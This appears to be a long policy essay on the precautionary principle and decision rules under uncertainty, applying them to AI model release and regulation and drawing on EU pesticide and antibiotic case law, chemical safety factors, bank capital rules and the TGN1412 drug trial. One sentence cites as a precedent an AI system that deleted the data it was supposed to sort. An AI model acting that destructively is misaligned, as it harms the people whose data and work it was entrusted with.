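One objection to Gardiner's principle is that it applies only when the decision is already easy. If $1 would remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, everyone would pay. But Sunstein points out that real precautions can be expensive and budgets are limited. Suppose a society faces 20 hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and 20 others that would be merely extremely bad, some of them 90% likely. Under maximin, it would deal with the possible catastrophes first, and removing even one might leave no money for the harms that are 90% likely.

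A precaution can also create a new danger of unknown probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying for unclear reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case harm the land animals that drink there. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with the iron acetate and −12 without it. Maximin therefore recommends doing nothing. Minimax regret recommends adding the iron acetate, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

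The same thing can happen with an AI release. In the original example, full release, staged release and hold had worst outcomes of −1,000, −200 and 0, so maximin chose hold. Suppose the developer now considers that, if it holds, a less careful rival might release a similar model first, with an outcome of −1,200 in the harmful world. The worst outcome of holding becomes −1,200, so maximin switches to staged release, even though the developer has learned nothing new about how dangerous the model is. Maximin would make the same switch if the chance of such a rival were one in a million.

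A developer who considered how likely the rival was to step in would be slower to switch from holding to staged release. In the harmful world, holding is better on average unless that chance is above one in six. At one in six, the expected payoff from holding is a sixth of −1,200, or −200, the same as from staged release.

Maximin's result also depends on whether holding back causes the rival to release. If the rival will release its model whatever the developer does, and the two models' harms add together, every option's worst outcome includes the extra 1,200. The worst outcomes are then −2,200 for full release, −1,400 for staged release and −1,200 for hold, so maximin again selects hold. A company can therefore change the result by changing its assumptions about competitors.

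### Unreliable estimates and the case for acting anyway

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory, which physics helps to supply for asteroid impacts. Forecasters have neither for human extinction caused by AI, so their estimates are guesses.

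Forecasters' track records can't validate their estimates of very small risks, because a habit of overstating such risks is practically undetectable. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

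In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) replied that regulators have often acted on risks they could not quantify, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson argues that policymakers can justifiably follow maximin when a new technology creates a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, and that for AI this means meaningful regulation now.

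Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the risk estimates are unreliable, but that does not show the risk is low. They prefer to leave development unrestricted because of a separate principle, that governments should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Tokson objects that the principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a great many existing laws.

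Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about something without precedent. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay and asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

Tokson is right that uncertainty alone does not justify doing nothing. But maximin favours regulation only if the worst case with regulation is better than the worst case without it, and the rival example shows how easily that condition can fail. Rawls's conditions would also require the forgone gains to matter little, which Tokson does not try to show. He sensibly concedes that regulation could be unjustified if the likely benefits of the innovation it impedes outweigh the harms. Someone following maximin could not make this concession, because the rule gives lost benefits no weight.

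Tokson also argues that the estimates are better supported than his opponents allow. An analyst can divide extinction into steps: AI surpasses human abilities, it fails to share human goals, and it displaces humanity. Each step has partial precedents, such as chess programs, a system that deleted the data it was supposed to sort, and the many species humans have wiped out. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of extinction.

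Multiplying the probabilities also compounds their uncertainty. If each of the three steps could have any probability from 10% to 90%, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 73%. The precedents help show that the threat is realistic, as Gardiner requires, but they do little to narrow this range. Expert opinion can't supply a reliable estimate either, although Tokson hopes it can. He writes that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more, but the median answer to the general question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

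Kapoor and Narayanan have since put more weight on the downsides of restrictions. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic interventions premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. In May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted, but said it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does, especially if less restrictive measures would work.

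Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments could limit because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to keep widening their controls, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat them. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology materials and helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software.

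This is a better argument than the one from unreliable numbers, because it covers what could go wrong under both policies. It is weaker against short delays, since a few months might be enough to repair the flaws that a new model can find. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they admit that the American government has done little to build resilience. Their own policy therefore has a worst case, in which the models arrive without the defences.

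Tokson has apparently not published a further reply. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024), published shortly before the exchange, sets out his fuller programme of advance oversight, litigation and international cooperation.

### Harms nobody thought of

Uncertainty leads Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute to nearly the opposite conclusion from Tokson's. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that rules based on risk management presume a knowledge of outcomes that nobody has for generative AI, and that they cannot prevent harms no one foresaw. Howell prefers rules for particular uses of AI and ways to compensate people after they are harmed. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes her proposal for an insurance fund, potentially an international one.

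In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell contrasts AI with medicines, where regulators know that the people at risk are those who take the drug. She also recalls the rule that required a man with a flag to walk in front of every car. The rule addressed the danger of runaway horses, although cars were easier to control than horses, and it taught pedestrians to watch for the flag instead of the car.

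Howell's argument is strong against rules meant to make AI safe in general, and for harms that money can repair. It is much weaker for the catastrophes at issue here. Regulators can identify a biological attack as a possible harm in advance, so they face ambiguity rather than ignorance. Compensation can't help people who have died, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt any fund. In the interview, Howell also cites a count of only 123 AI incidents in 2023, but a low number of small incidents provides very little evidence about a rare catastrophe.

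Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, agree that analysts have failed to anticipate many of the risks of frontier AI, and warn against inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios. This would turn some ignorance into ambiguity, which decision rules can at least handle.

### Narrower versions of the principle

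Steel describes the critics' case against the precautionary principle as a dilemma. A weak version says only that uncertainty does not justify inaction, which hardly anyone disputes. A strong version demands precaution against every serious and scientifically plausible hazard, but precautions have hazards of their own, so it often forbids the step it recommends. Gardiner's version avoids this contradiction, but Steel thinks it is arguably trivial, because even rules that often conflict with maximin agree with maximin in the easy cases it covers.

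A common repair is to apply the precautionary principle only to threats that pass a threshold of plausibility. Steel replies that a threshold does not help when the dangers of the precaution also pass it. The danger from a less careful rival is at least as plausible as most scenarios of AI catastrophe, so both would probably pass a fixed threshold.

Plausibility is also hard to define without bringing probabilities back. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has in effect judged its probability to be trivial. The philosopher David Resnik tries to separate plausibility from probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges plausibility by scientific arguments, using criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent, and accepts that a plausible threat may be almost certain not to happen.

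For AI, the threshold cannot require precedent, since that would exclude every unprecedented harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that all forecasts of future marginal risks involve some speculation. A regulator could instead ask for a specific route to the harm, with some evidence for each step. Tests showing that a model helps novices with a difficult stage of making a pathogen would count as such evidence, but a bare assertion that AI might kill everyone would not. Likewise, a company that justifies release by pointing to a reckless rival should have to show that the rival has a comparable model and is more likely to release it if the company waits. Courts have faced similar questions about plausibility in environmental cases.

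Steel answers the dilemma with proportionality, the idea that precautions should correspond to the risks. He develops it partly through a consistency requirement that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. In the release example with the rival, a version that forbids any option that could plausibly lead to a loss of more than 500 rules out full release and holding, but allows staged release. If the limit were 100, it would rule out all three, and the regulator would have to raise the limit or find a safer option, such as a smaller first stage.

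Proportionality also allows for degrees of caution. Farber describes several versions of Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm. The mildest only requires regulators to take highly unlikely catastrophes into account. A stricter one requires a margin of safety, like insurance, with the size of the margin depending on its cost. Only the strictest requires regulators to try to eliminate the worst case. On this scale, a regulator would need a much stronger reason to stop a release than to slow it or require more testing.

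Another way to narrow the principle is to apply it only to irreversible harm. Resnik treats irreversibility as part of what makes a threat serious. This counts heavily against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because the company cannot recall them. It can withdraw a hosted model, but that would not stop a pandemic someone had already started with the model's help. Hosted access is therefore safer only if the company notices the danger before the harm becomes permanent. Delay can also do irreversible harm, because some people may die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped to find. Still, a regulator can end a delay as soon as the evidence improves.

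## Acting before harm is proved: environmental regulation

Regulators, unlike philosophers, must decide exactly how plausible a threat has to be before it justifies precautions, because companies whose products they restrict may sue. European judges have had to decide how much evidence is enough, and their rulings on animal feed and pesticides determine much of what the precautionary principle means in practice.

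### Rio and Wingspread

Governments committed to the precautionary principle before they agreed on what it required. In 1987, North Sea countries accepted that they might have to control dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" linked them to damage. Three years later, they promised to act on some pollutants even where no scientific evidence proved a link.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government can still decline to act on the grounds that the damage would be minor, that the measure would cost too much, or that it lacks the means.

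The *Wingspread Statement* goes much further. It came from a meeting of academics and campaigners that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American group, held in Wisconsin in January 1998. The statement calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the precautions need not be cost-effective. The statement also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

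Suppose one laboratory study suggests that a common pesticide harms fish. Under the Rio wording, a minister cannot refuse to act merely because the study is inconclusive, but can refuse on the grounds that a ban would ruin farmers. Under the Wingspread wording, the minister should take some precaution, and the manufacturer has to show that the pesticide is safe.

The two texts roughly match the weak and strong versions in Steel's dilemma, although Wingspread is less extreme than its critics sometimes suggest. It requires people to examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing, and does not say which precaution to take. A regulator who examined the alternatives properly would notice if the precaution was more dangerous than the pesticide. But neither text says how much evidence a threat needs before the principle applies.

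### The European procedure

The European Union's treaty requires environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle but does not define it. The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, would apply the principle.

The procedure starts when someone identifies a possible harm. Scientists then evaluate it as completely as the data allow. They ask what the substance or process could do, how the effect varies with the dose, who is exposed, and how likely and severe the damage would be. They also report what they don't know and which assumptions they used to fill the gaps.

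Scientists have routine ways of being cautious, such as setting the permitted dose well below the level that harmed laboratory animals. The Commission counts these as part of ordinary risk assessment. The precautionary principle applies only when the data are too poor for such methods to settle the matter, for instance because scientists suspect a causal link but have not demonstrated it. There must still be "reasonable grounds for concern". A minority scientific opinion can supply them if the scientists who hold it are credible, and the evidence need not be numerical. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also invokes the principle, in a recital.)

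American regulators have sometimes ignored risks because they could not quantify them. Farber criticises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for refusing, for this reason, to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements. He calls a policy of ignoring all harms that cannot be quantified "literally a recipe for disaster".

Once the scientists have reported, politicians decide how much risk society should accept. The Commission calls this "an eminently political responsibility" and offers no formula for it. Like α in Farber's rule, the chosen level of protection expresses a value judgement that no evidence can supply. Politicians may also decide to do nothing, pay for research or warn the public.

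Any restriction must be proportionate. It should not aim at zero risk, and officials should consider milder options, such as reducing exposure, before a ban. They should treat similar products alike. They must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, although they may give health more weight than money. The Commission adds that a restriction may be proportionate even if the harm would appear only in ten or twenty years, because such harm can be prevented only at the time of exposure.

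The restriction is provisional. In the Commission's view, this means that it stays in force for as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high, not until a set date, and that officials have to re-examine it as research advances. World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health are stricter. A country that restricts a product on insufficient evidence must look for better evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". The Commission accepts that tight budgets and other political priorities should not excuse long delays.

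The Commission rejects Wingspread's general rule on the burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale. For other products, officials may decide case by case to put the burden on the producer.

### Pfizer and the hypothetical risk

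The leading judgment on how much evidence the precautionary principle requires concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of antibiotics that doctors use against human infections. Danish scientists feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the drug and pass the resistance on to bacteria in people, so that the related human medicines would stop working. Denmark banned virginiamycin as a feed additive (Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*).

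The Commission consulted its scientific committee on animal nutrition, which replied in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The committee wanted quantitative evidence of how much resistance came from livestock. Denmark then submitted new evidence of transfer of resistance from an experiment on live rats, but the committee said it added nothing new. In December 1998 the EU's governments nevertheless withdrew permission for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the court now called the General Court to annul the decision.

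Pfizer lost in 2002, when the court held that public authorities do not have to prove that a risk is real or how serious it would be, because waiting for the harm to appear would defeat the purpose of precaution. But they cannot rely on a purely hypothetical risk, "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified".

The General Court of the European Union restated the Pfizer test in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018) and clarified why it excludes hypothetical risks. Zero risk does not exist, and science generally cannot prove that a product carries none. If conjecture were enough, officials could therefore ban any product, and its producer could not rebut them. The court set a standard between conjecture and proof, requiring that the data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk.

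In Pfizer's case, the suspected harm had a specific mechanism. The drug would make bacteria in animals resistant, the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, and treatment would then fail. The authorities had three studies linking the use of virginiamycin in feed to resistance in humans, and reports of antibiotic resistance from around the world. Nobody could say how often resistance passed from animals to people. The court accepted this uncertainty because resistance is practically irreversible and doctors might need the drugs later, even if they rarely used them at the time.

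A test showing that an AI model helps novices with part of the work of making a pathogen would resemble the rat experiment. It would provide evidence for one step toward harm without showing how often anyone would complete all the steps.

The court was stricter about procedure. Authorities must base their decision on expert advice that is excellent, independent and transparent. They may depart from their scientific committee's opinion only if they give reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. Judges then look only for manifest errors and do not choose between competing scientific views.

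Even so, the court applied these requirements leniently. It excused the lack of a proper committee opinion on the rat experiment because the authorities already knew enough to interpret the experiment. In a parallel case about bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics, the Commission had not consulted the committee about that use of the drug at all. The court let the Commission rely on the committee's opinions about the other antibiotics and on reports from other bodies.

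Segnana approves of the outcome because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable. That is true, but Pfizer also disputed whether the data showed a risk, which is a scientific question. A better defence is that the committee had looked for an immediate danger in Denmark, whereas the governments were worried about long-term danger across the EU.

### The neonicotinoids, from trigger to review

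The EU's restrictions on three insecticides show how the procedure works over time. Clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam are neonicotinoids, which farmers often apply as a seed coating. The EU approved them between 2006 and 2008. In 2008 and 2009, misuse of the products killed honeybee colonies in several incidents, and in 2010 the Commission tightened the conditions of use. A new pesticide law that took effect in 2011 also raised the standard for protecting bees. Either their exposure had to be negligible, or the product had to have no unacceptable effects on the survival and development of colonies.

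In March 2012 the journal *Science* published two studies suggesting that ordinary levels of neonicotinoids could seriously harm honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to check them. EFSA first found that the test concentrations were higher than those normally found in nectar, and it called for more research. But its fuller assessment in January 2013 identified high acute risks to bees from dust released during sowing and from contaminated nectar and pollen on some crops. It also listed many gaps in the data.

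The choice of how much risk to accept was political, as the Commission had said. The member states could not reach the majority needed to approve or reject restrictions, so the Commission adopted them itself in May 2013. It prohibited most uses on about 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers. Farmers could still use the insecticides in greenhouses and spray some crops after flowering.

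Bayer and Syngenta, which made the insecticides, went to court, and Syngenta claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation. In 2018 the General Court of the European Union dismissed both cases. A company seeking approval must show that its product meets the standard. If the Commission wants to withdraw an approval early, it bears the burden of proof, but it needs only "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts about safety, even if scientific uncertainty remains.

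The judges also accepted that this would produce some false alarms. EFSA had about eight months for its assessment, and with more time it might have ruled out some risks. The court decided that the Commission could put speed ahead of completeness.

But the Commission also had to consider the drawbacks of acting. According to the court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions introduced at EU level* (2018), judges on the same day annulled most of a similar measure against fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF. The Commission had not compared the consequences of restricting fipronil with those of not restricting it, and the court held that this omission itself breached the precautionary principle. A regulator who considered only the worst case of permitting a product would therefore lose in an EU court.

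Bayer appealed, and in 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions. It went further than the lower court in one respect, ruling that the Commission may reopen an approval at any time, even without new scientific knowledge. Once the Commission produces solid evidence of reasonable doubt, the company must prove that its product meets the standard. The Commission does not have to wait for ongoing studies or give the company time to start new ones.

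Part of Bayer's appeal concerned a gap in the evidence. The law protects colonies, but much of the evidence was about individual bees. Everyone agreed that harm to individual bees was connected to harm to colonies, but nobody knew how many deaths a colony could withstand. The court held that the Commission could act before that number was known.

Bayer complained that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence (Abnett, 2021). This fairly describes when the Commission can start a review, but it would exaggerate the Commission's power to impose bans, which still require solid evidence and an examination of the costs.

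By then the restrictions had become much wider. The 2013 regulation required the Commission to begin reviewing new scientific information within two years. EFSA finished that review in February 2018 and concluded that most uses of the three insecticides posed a risk to honeybees or wild bees. EU countries then voted to ban all outdoor use, according to Farmers Weekly's *Bayer disappointed after neonics legal challenge rejected*. The review supports the original alarm about the risk, but it does not show how many colonies the restrictions saved.

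The ban also had costs for farmers. Bloomberg's *Bayer Loses Fight Over Chemicals EU Blamed for Killing Bees* (2021) reports that French sugar beet growers suffered heavy losses from a virus spread by aphids, which neonicotinoids help to control. In response, France allowed treated beet seed again for three years, through 2023, and EFSA set out to examine 21 emergency authorisations that EU countries had issued for sugar beet. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that governments could not use emergency authorisations to bypass an explicit EU ban on treated seeds, and France dropped its exemption for that year. The approvals of all three insecticides had already lapsed in 2019 and 2020, after their makers stopped seeking renewal.

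### How often precaution was a false alarm

A single case can't show whether precautionary rules restrict too many safe products. The best-known attempt to find out is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), by Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms by searching the literature on science policy and asking experts on regulation.

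They judged only four of the 88, or about 5%, to be genuine false alarms. These were the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came, measures against the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and precautions against southern corn leaf blight. They concluded that fear of false alarms was not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

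The other 84 alarms were not necessarily right. Some of the risks were real, but in other cases the science was still unsettled, or regulators had never acted on the alleged risk, so no restriction could have been mistaken. In others, a measure had reduced one risk but increased another.

The 5% is also not an estimate of how often precautionary measures are mistaken. To calculate that, researchers would need a list of all such measures and the truth about each risk, but they had only the cases that people had complained about. Those cases should include an unusually high share of real false alarms, so the finding does weaken the critics' favourite examples. But they exclude any false alarm that nobody noticed. Some unsettled cases may also stay unsettled because a restriction has stopped people from using the product and learning whether it was safe.

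Most of the more than 30 case studies in the European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports (2001 and 2013) describe the opposite mistake, in which authorities acted late on a hazard. British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. The reports also cover antibiotics in animal feed, which a British committee recommended restricting in 1969, almost thirty years before the EU's decision on virginiamycin.

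These histories show how damaging a missed harm can be. They are much weaker evidence about how often regulators should heed an early warning, because the agency mostly chose warnings that had turned out to be right. Someone reading about asbestos in 1898 would also have seen warnings about things that later proved harmless.

Critics of precaution reply that collections like these undercount forgone benefits. Doctors can diagnose and count the victims of asbestos, but people who would have lived longer with a product that nobody developed can't be identified, so they don't appear in case studies. Sorting alarms into true and false also ignores the size of a restriction's costs. A restriction can address a real risk and still do more harm than good, and Farber acknowledges that overregulating new technologies can damage public health.

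Japan's decision to shut down its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011 is a rare case where researchers tried to measure the harm caused by a precaution. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) finds that the shutdown raised electricity prices, which led people to use less heating, and that more people died in cold weather as a result. It estimates that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. But they should be compared with the deaths that further accidents would have caused if the reactors had kept running, and nobody has a credible probability for such accidents.

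The critics are right that the 2007 review can't show that precaution costs little. But nobody has counted the unseen costs, so they could be large or small. A practical response, based on the fipronil judgment, is to make regulators estimate the costs of each restriction before they impose it.

### A threshold and a date

The Pfizer standard supplies the threshold of evidence that the Rio and Wingspread texts lack, but the European rules are weaker on timing. Tying a review to scientific progress makes sense only if somebody is doing the research, and a company that has lost a market may decide that further studies aren't worth paying for. The neonicotinoid regulation set a date for starting the review but not for finishing it, and EFSA finished nearly five years after the restrictions began.

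Unlike the restrictions on neonicotinoids, the approvals had an expiry date. EU law limited the first approval of a pesticide ingredient to ten years at most, after which the company had to make its case again. So when the makers of the neonicotinoids gave up on renewal, the approvals ended without the Commission having to prove anything more.

Adding a deadline would only partly solve the problem, because what happens on that date matters as much as the date itself. The company gains by withholding data until the deadline if the restriction then ends automatically, and the regulator has little reason to hurry if it continues automatically. A better rule would require the regulator to publish a new decision with reasons by the deadline, and would specify at the start who must produce the missing evidence. For a frontier AI model, the deadline would have to be weeks or months away, because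 few people would still want the model after five years.

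## Safety factors where data are missing

A safety factor gives a company a reason to produce missing evidence even without a deadline. The regulator starts with the limit that the existing data support and divides it by a fixed number for each gap in the data. The company can sell its product under a stricter limit than it might otherwise have had, and can get a looser limit by paying for better studies. Regulators have used safety factors for chemicals since the 1950s, and bank supervisors use versions of them for assets whose prices are hard to observe.

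### Dividing by a hundred

Toxicologists give a chemical to groups of animals at different doses and note the highest dose at which they see no harm. In 1954, Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed dividing that dose by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people. As *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment* explains, the 100 is the product of two factors of 10. People may be up to ten times as sensitive as the animals, and susceptible people may be up to ten times as sensitive as average ones.

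Take a pesticide that does rats no visible harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The limit for people is then

10 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per day

or 2 milligrams a day for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. Regulators may divide again if the study was short, or if even the lowest dose tested did some harm.

For pesticides in food, the US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 adds another factor of 10 to protect infants and children, which cuts this child's limit to 0.2 milligrams. *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* quotes the Act's two reasons, which are possible harm before and after birth and gaps in the data about children. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies the extra factor by default and may choose a smaller one only if "reliable data" show that children will still be safe. It has done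 so for pyrethroids, a common class of insecticides, according to National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids*. But in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2011), a court held that the agency had to explain why it had left the factor out of some assessments of the insecticide dichlorvos.

The extra factor gives companies a reason to test only if they expect good results. In the example, a company with no data on young animals gets a limit of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. If it runs the study and the regulator then drops the extra factor, the new limit is a hundredth of the highest dose that leaves young animals unharmed. The limit rises if that dose is above 1 milligram per kilogram and falls if it is below. A company that suspects its product is especially dangerous to the young would rather keep the factor than run the study, so a regulator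 may still have to require some studies.

Safety factors resemble maxmin expected utility in that the regulator assumes a value near the unfavourable end of a range, though of sensitivities rather than probabilities. But the end of the range is set by convention. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces the history of the factor of 100 and concludes that toxicologists meant it to be adequate, not to cover the worst case. A committee of the US National Academies warned that this factor is probably too small for vulnerable people exposed to many chemicals and other stresses at once. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* suggests that regulators use at least 42 instead of 10 for differences between people, unless they have robust data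 on the chemical. That would lower the basic limit in the example from 0.1 to about 0.024.

### Charging banks for missing prices

Banks record many assets at their current market price, but some bonds and derivatives trade so rarely that the recorded price is partly a guess. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016) requires banks to calculate a second, more cautious figure, the prudent value. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2020), defines it as the value at which a bank is 90% confident that it could exit the position. The bank deducts the difference between the recorded price and the prudent value from its core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

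If a bank records a bond at €100 million but is 90% confident of getting at least €94 million for it, the bank deducts roughly €6 million. If other investors then start trading the bond at similar prices, the prudent value might rise to €99 million and the deduction fall to €1 million. *Prudent Valuation* describes a cruder option that lets institutions with less than €15 billion of such assets and liabilities deduct 0.1% of the total. A bank with €10 billion would deduct €10 million and avoid estimating nine separate adjustments.

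A safety margin based on measured uncertainty grows during market turmoil. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, prices varied so widely that the required deductions from banks' capital could have risen sharply just when banks needed that capital, so the EU temporarily relaxed the calculation.

The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, has a stricter rule for data that are too thin to support an estimate. Banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. The models rely on past movements in "risk factors", such as an interest rate or the price of oil. A bank can keep a risk factor in its model if it can show at least 100 real prices from the past year, or 24 that are reasonably spread out. Montoro, Becker and Popken explain in *Identification and capitalisation of non-modellable risk factors* that risk factors without enough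 real prices face conservative capital requirements instead.

The EU's version of the rule, in Better Regulation's *Article 325bk Calculation of stress scenario risk measure* (2019), bases the capital requirement on the loss the bank would suffer if an extreme shock hit that risk factor. According to the Council of the EU, supervisors who are not satisfied with a bank's scenario can impose a standard one. The EBA's *Final Draft RTS on Stress Scenario Risk Measure* also includes an "uncertainty compensation factor", which raises the requirement when there are few observations. Under the BIS's Basel standards, banks cannot use their own models for securitised products, which bundle many loans together.

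These rules reward banks for finding better price data, much as the children's factor rewards pesticide makers for running studies. Unlike most other safety rules, they also measure the uncertainty, the margin and the possible loss in money, so the capital a bank sets aside can pay for the loss if it happens.

### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006 the German company TeGenero tested an antibody, TGN1412, on people for the first time. The drug activates T cells, a type of immune cell, and the company hoped it would treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram for four weeks. The volunteers in London received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose.

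Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo, with ten minutes between infusions. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that all six men given the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

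TeGenero had been cautious by the standards of the time. Sims reconstructs the arithmetic in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. Adjusting for body size converted the monkeys' dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram into a human equivalent of 16. The usual tenfold safety factor would have allowed a first human dose of 1.6, but TeGenero divided by 160 to get 0.1.

The margin failed partly because the monkeys could not show the harm. TGN1412 binds to a molecule called CD28. In people, the reaction came from a group of T cells that carry CD28. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the same cells in these monkeys lack it, which nobody knew in 2006. The 50 milligrams was therefore not a useful measure of a safe dose for this kind of harm, and dividing it by a larger number would not have made it one.

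The second problem was that dividing the dose by 160 reduced the drug's binding to its target by only about a tenth. Sims calculates that the reduced dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, puts about 20 molecules of the drug into the blood for every molecule of CD28 on the T cells there, enough to occupy 90% of the CD28. By the same calculation, the human equivalent of the monkeys' dose would occupy almost 100%.

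*Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* (Langenhorst, Tabares et al., 2018) recounts later experiments on human cells in which the concentration from the 2006 London trial triggered the maximum release of inflammatory substances, while lower concentrations triggered none. A new trial then gave volunteers between a thousandth and a fourteenth of the London dose and saw no adverse effects. Raising the dose at most fourteenfold was therefore enough to go from no visible harm to organ failure.

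Like TGN1412, fialuridine harmed people despite a large safety margin. This hepatitis B treatment killed five people in a 1993 trial, although animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the deaths to a transporter that only humans have, which carries the drug into mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. Attarwala notes that 43 patients had earlier taken fialuridine for two or four weeks without obvious liver damage, whereas the poisoning in the later trial appeared in the thirteenth week. A margin on the dose gives little protection against harm that depends on how long people take the drug.

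### Starting from the lowest active dose

Sims asks, "Why start with the highest dose you think is safe?" A trial can instead start from the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people, known as the minimum anticipated biological effect level. Sims calculates this level for TGN1412 in two ways. The first uses a 2003 laboratory study of the mouse antibody from which TeGenero had developed the drug. The lowest concentration that made human T cells multiply in that study corresponds to a dose of about 0.003 milligrams per kilogram. The second finds the dose at which the drug would occupy no more than 10% of the CD28 molecules. That dose is about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the volunteers received. TeGenero would have needed a safety factor of 16,000 to reach it from the monkey data.

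Under the older method, the main evidence was a high dose that had hurt no animal, and the safety factor covered whatever might differ in people. The newer method gives less weight to the absence of observed harm. Researchers have to explain how the drug acts on human cells and work out the dose at which that action begins. They rely less on animals being similar to people, but they have to understand the mechanism. For example, a calculation based on fialuridine's intended effect on the virus could easily have missed its unintended effect on mitochondria.

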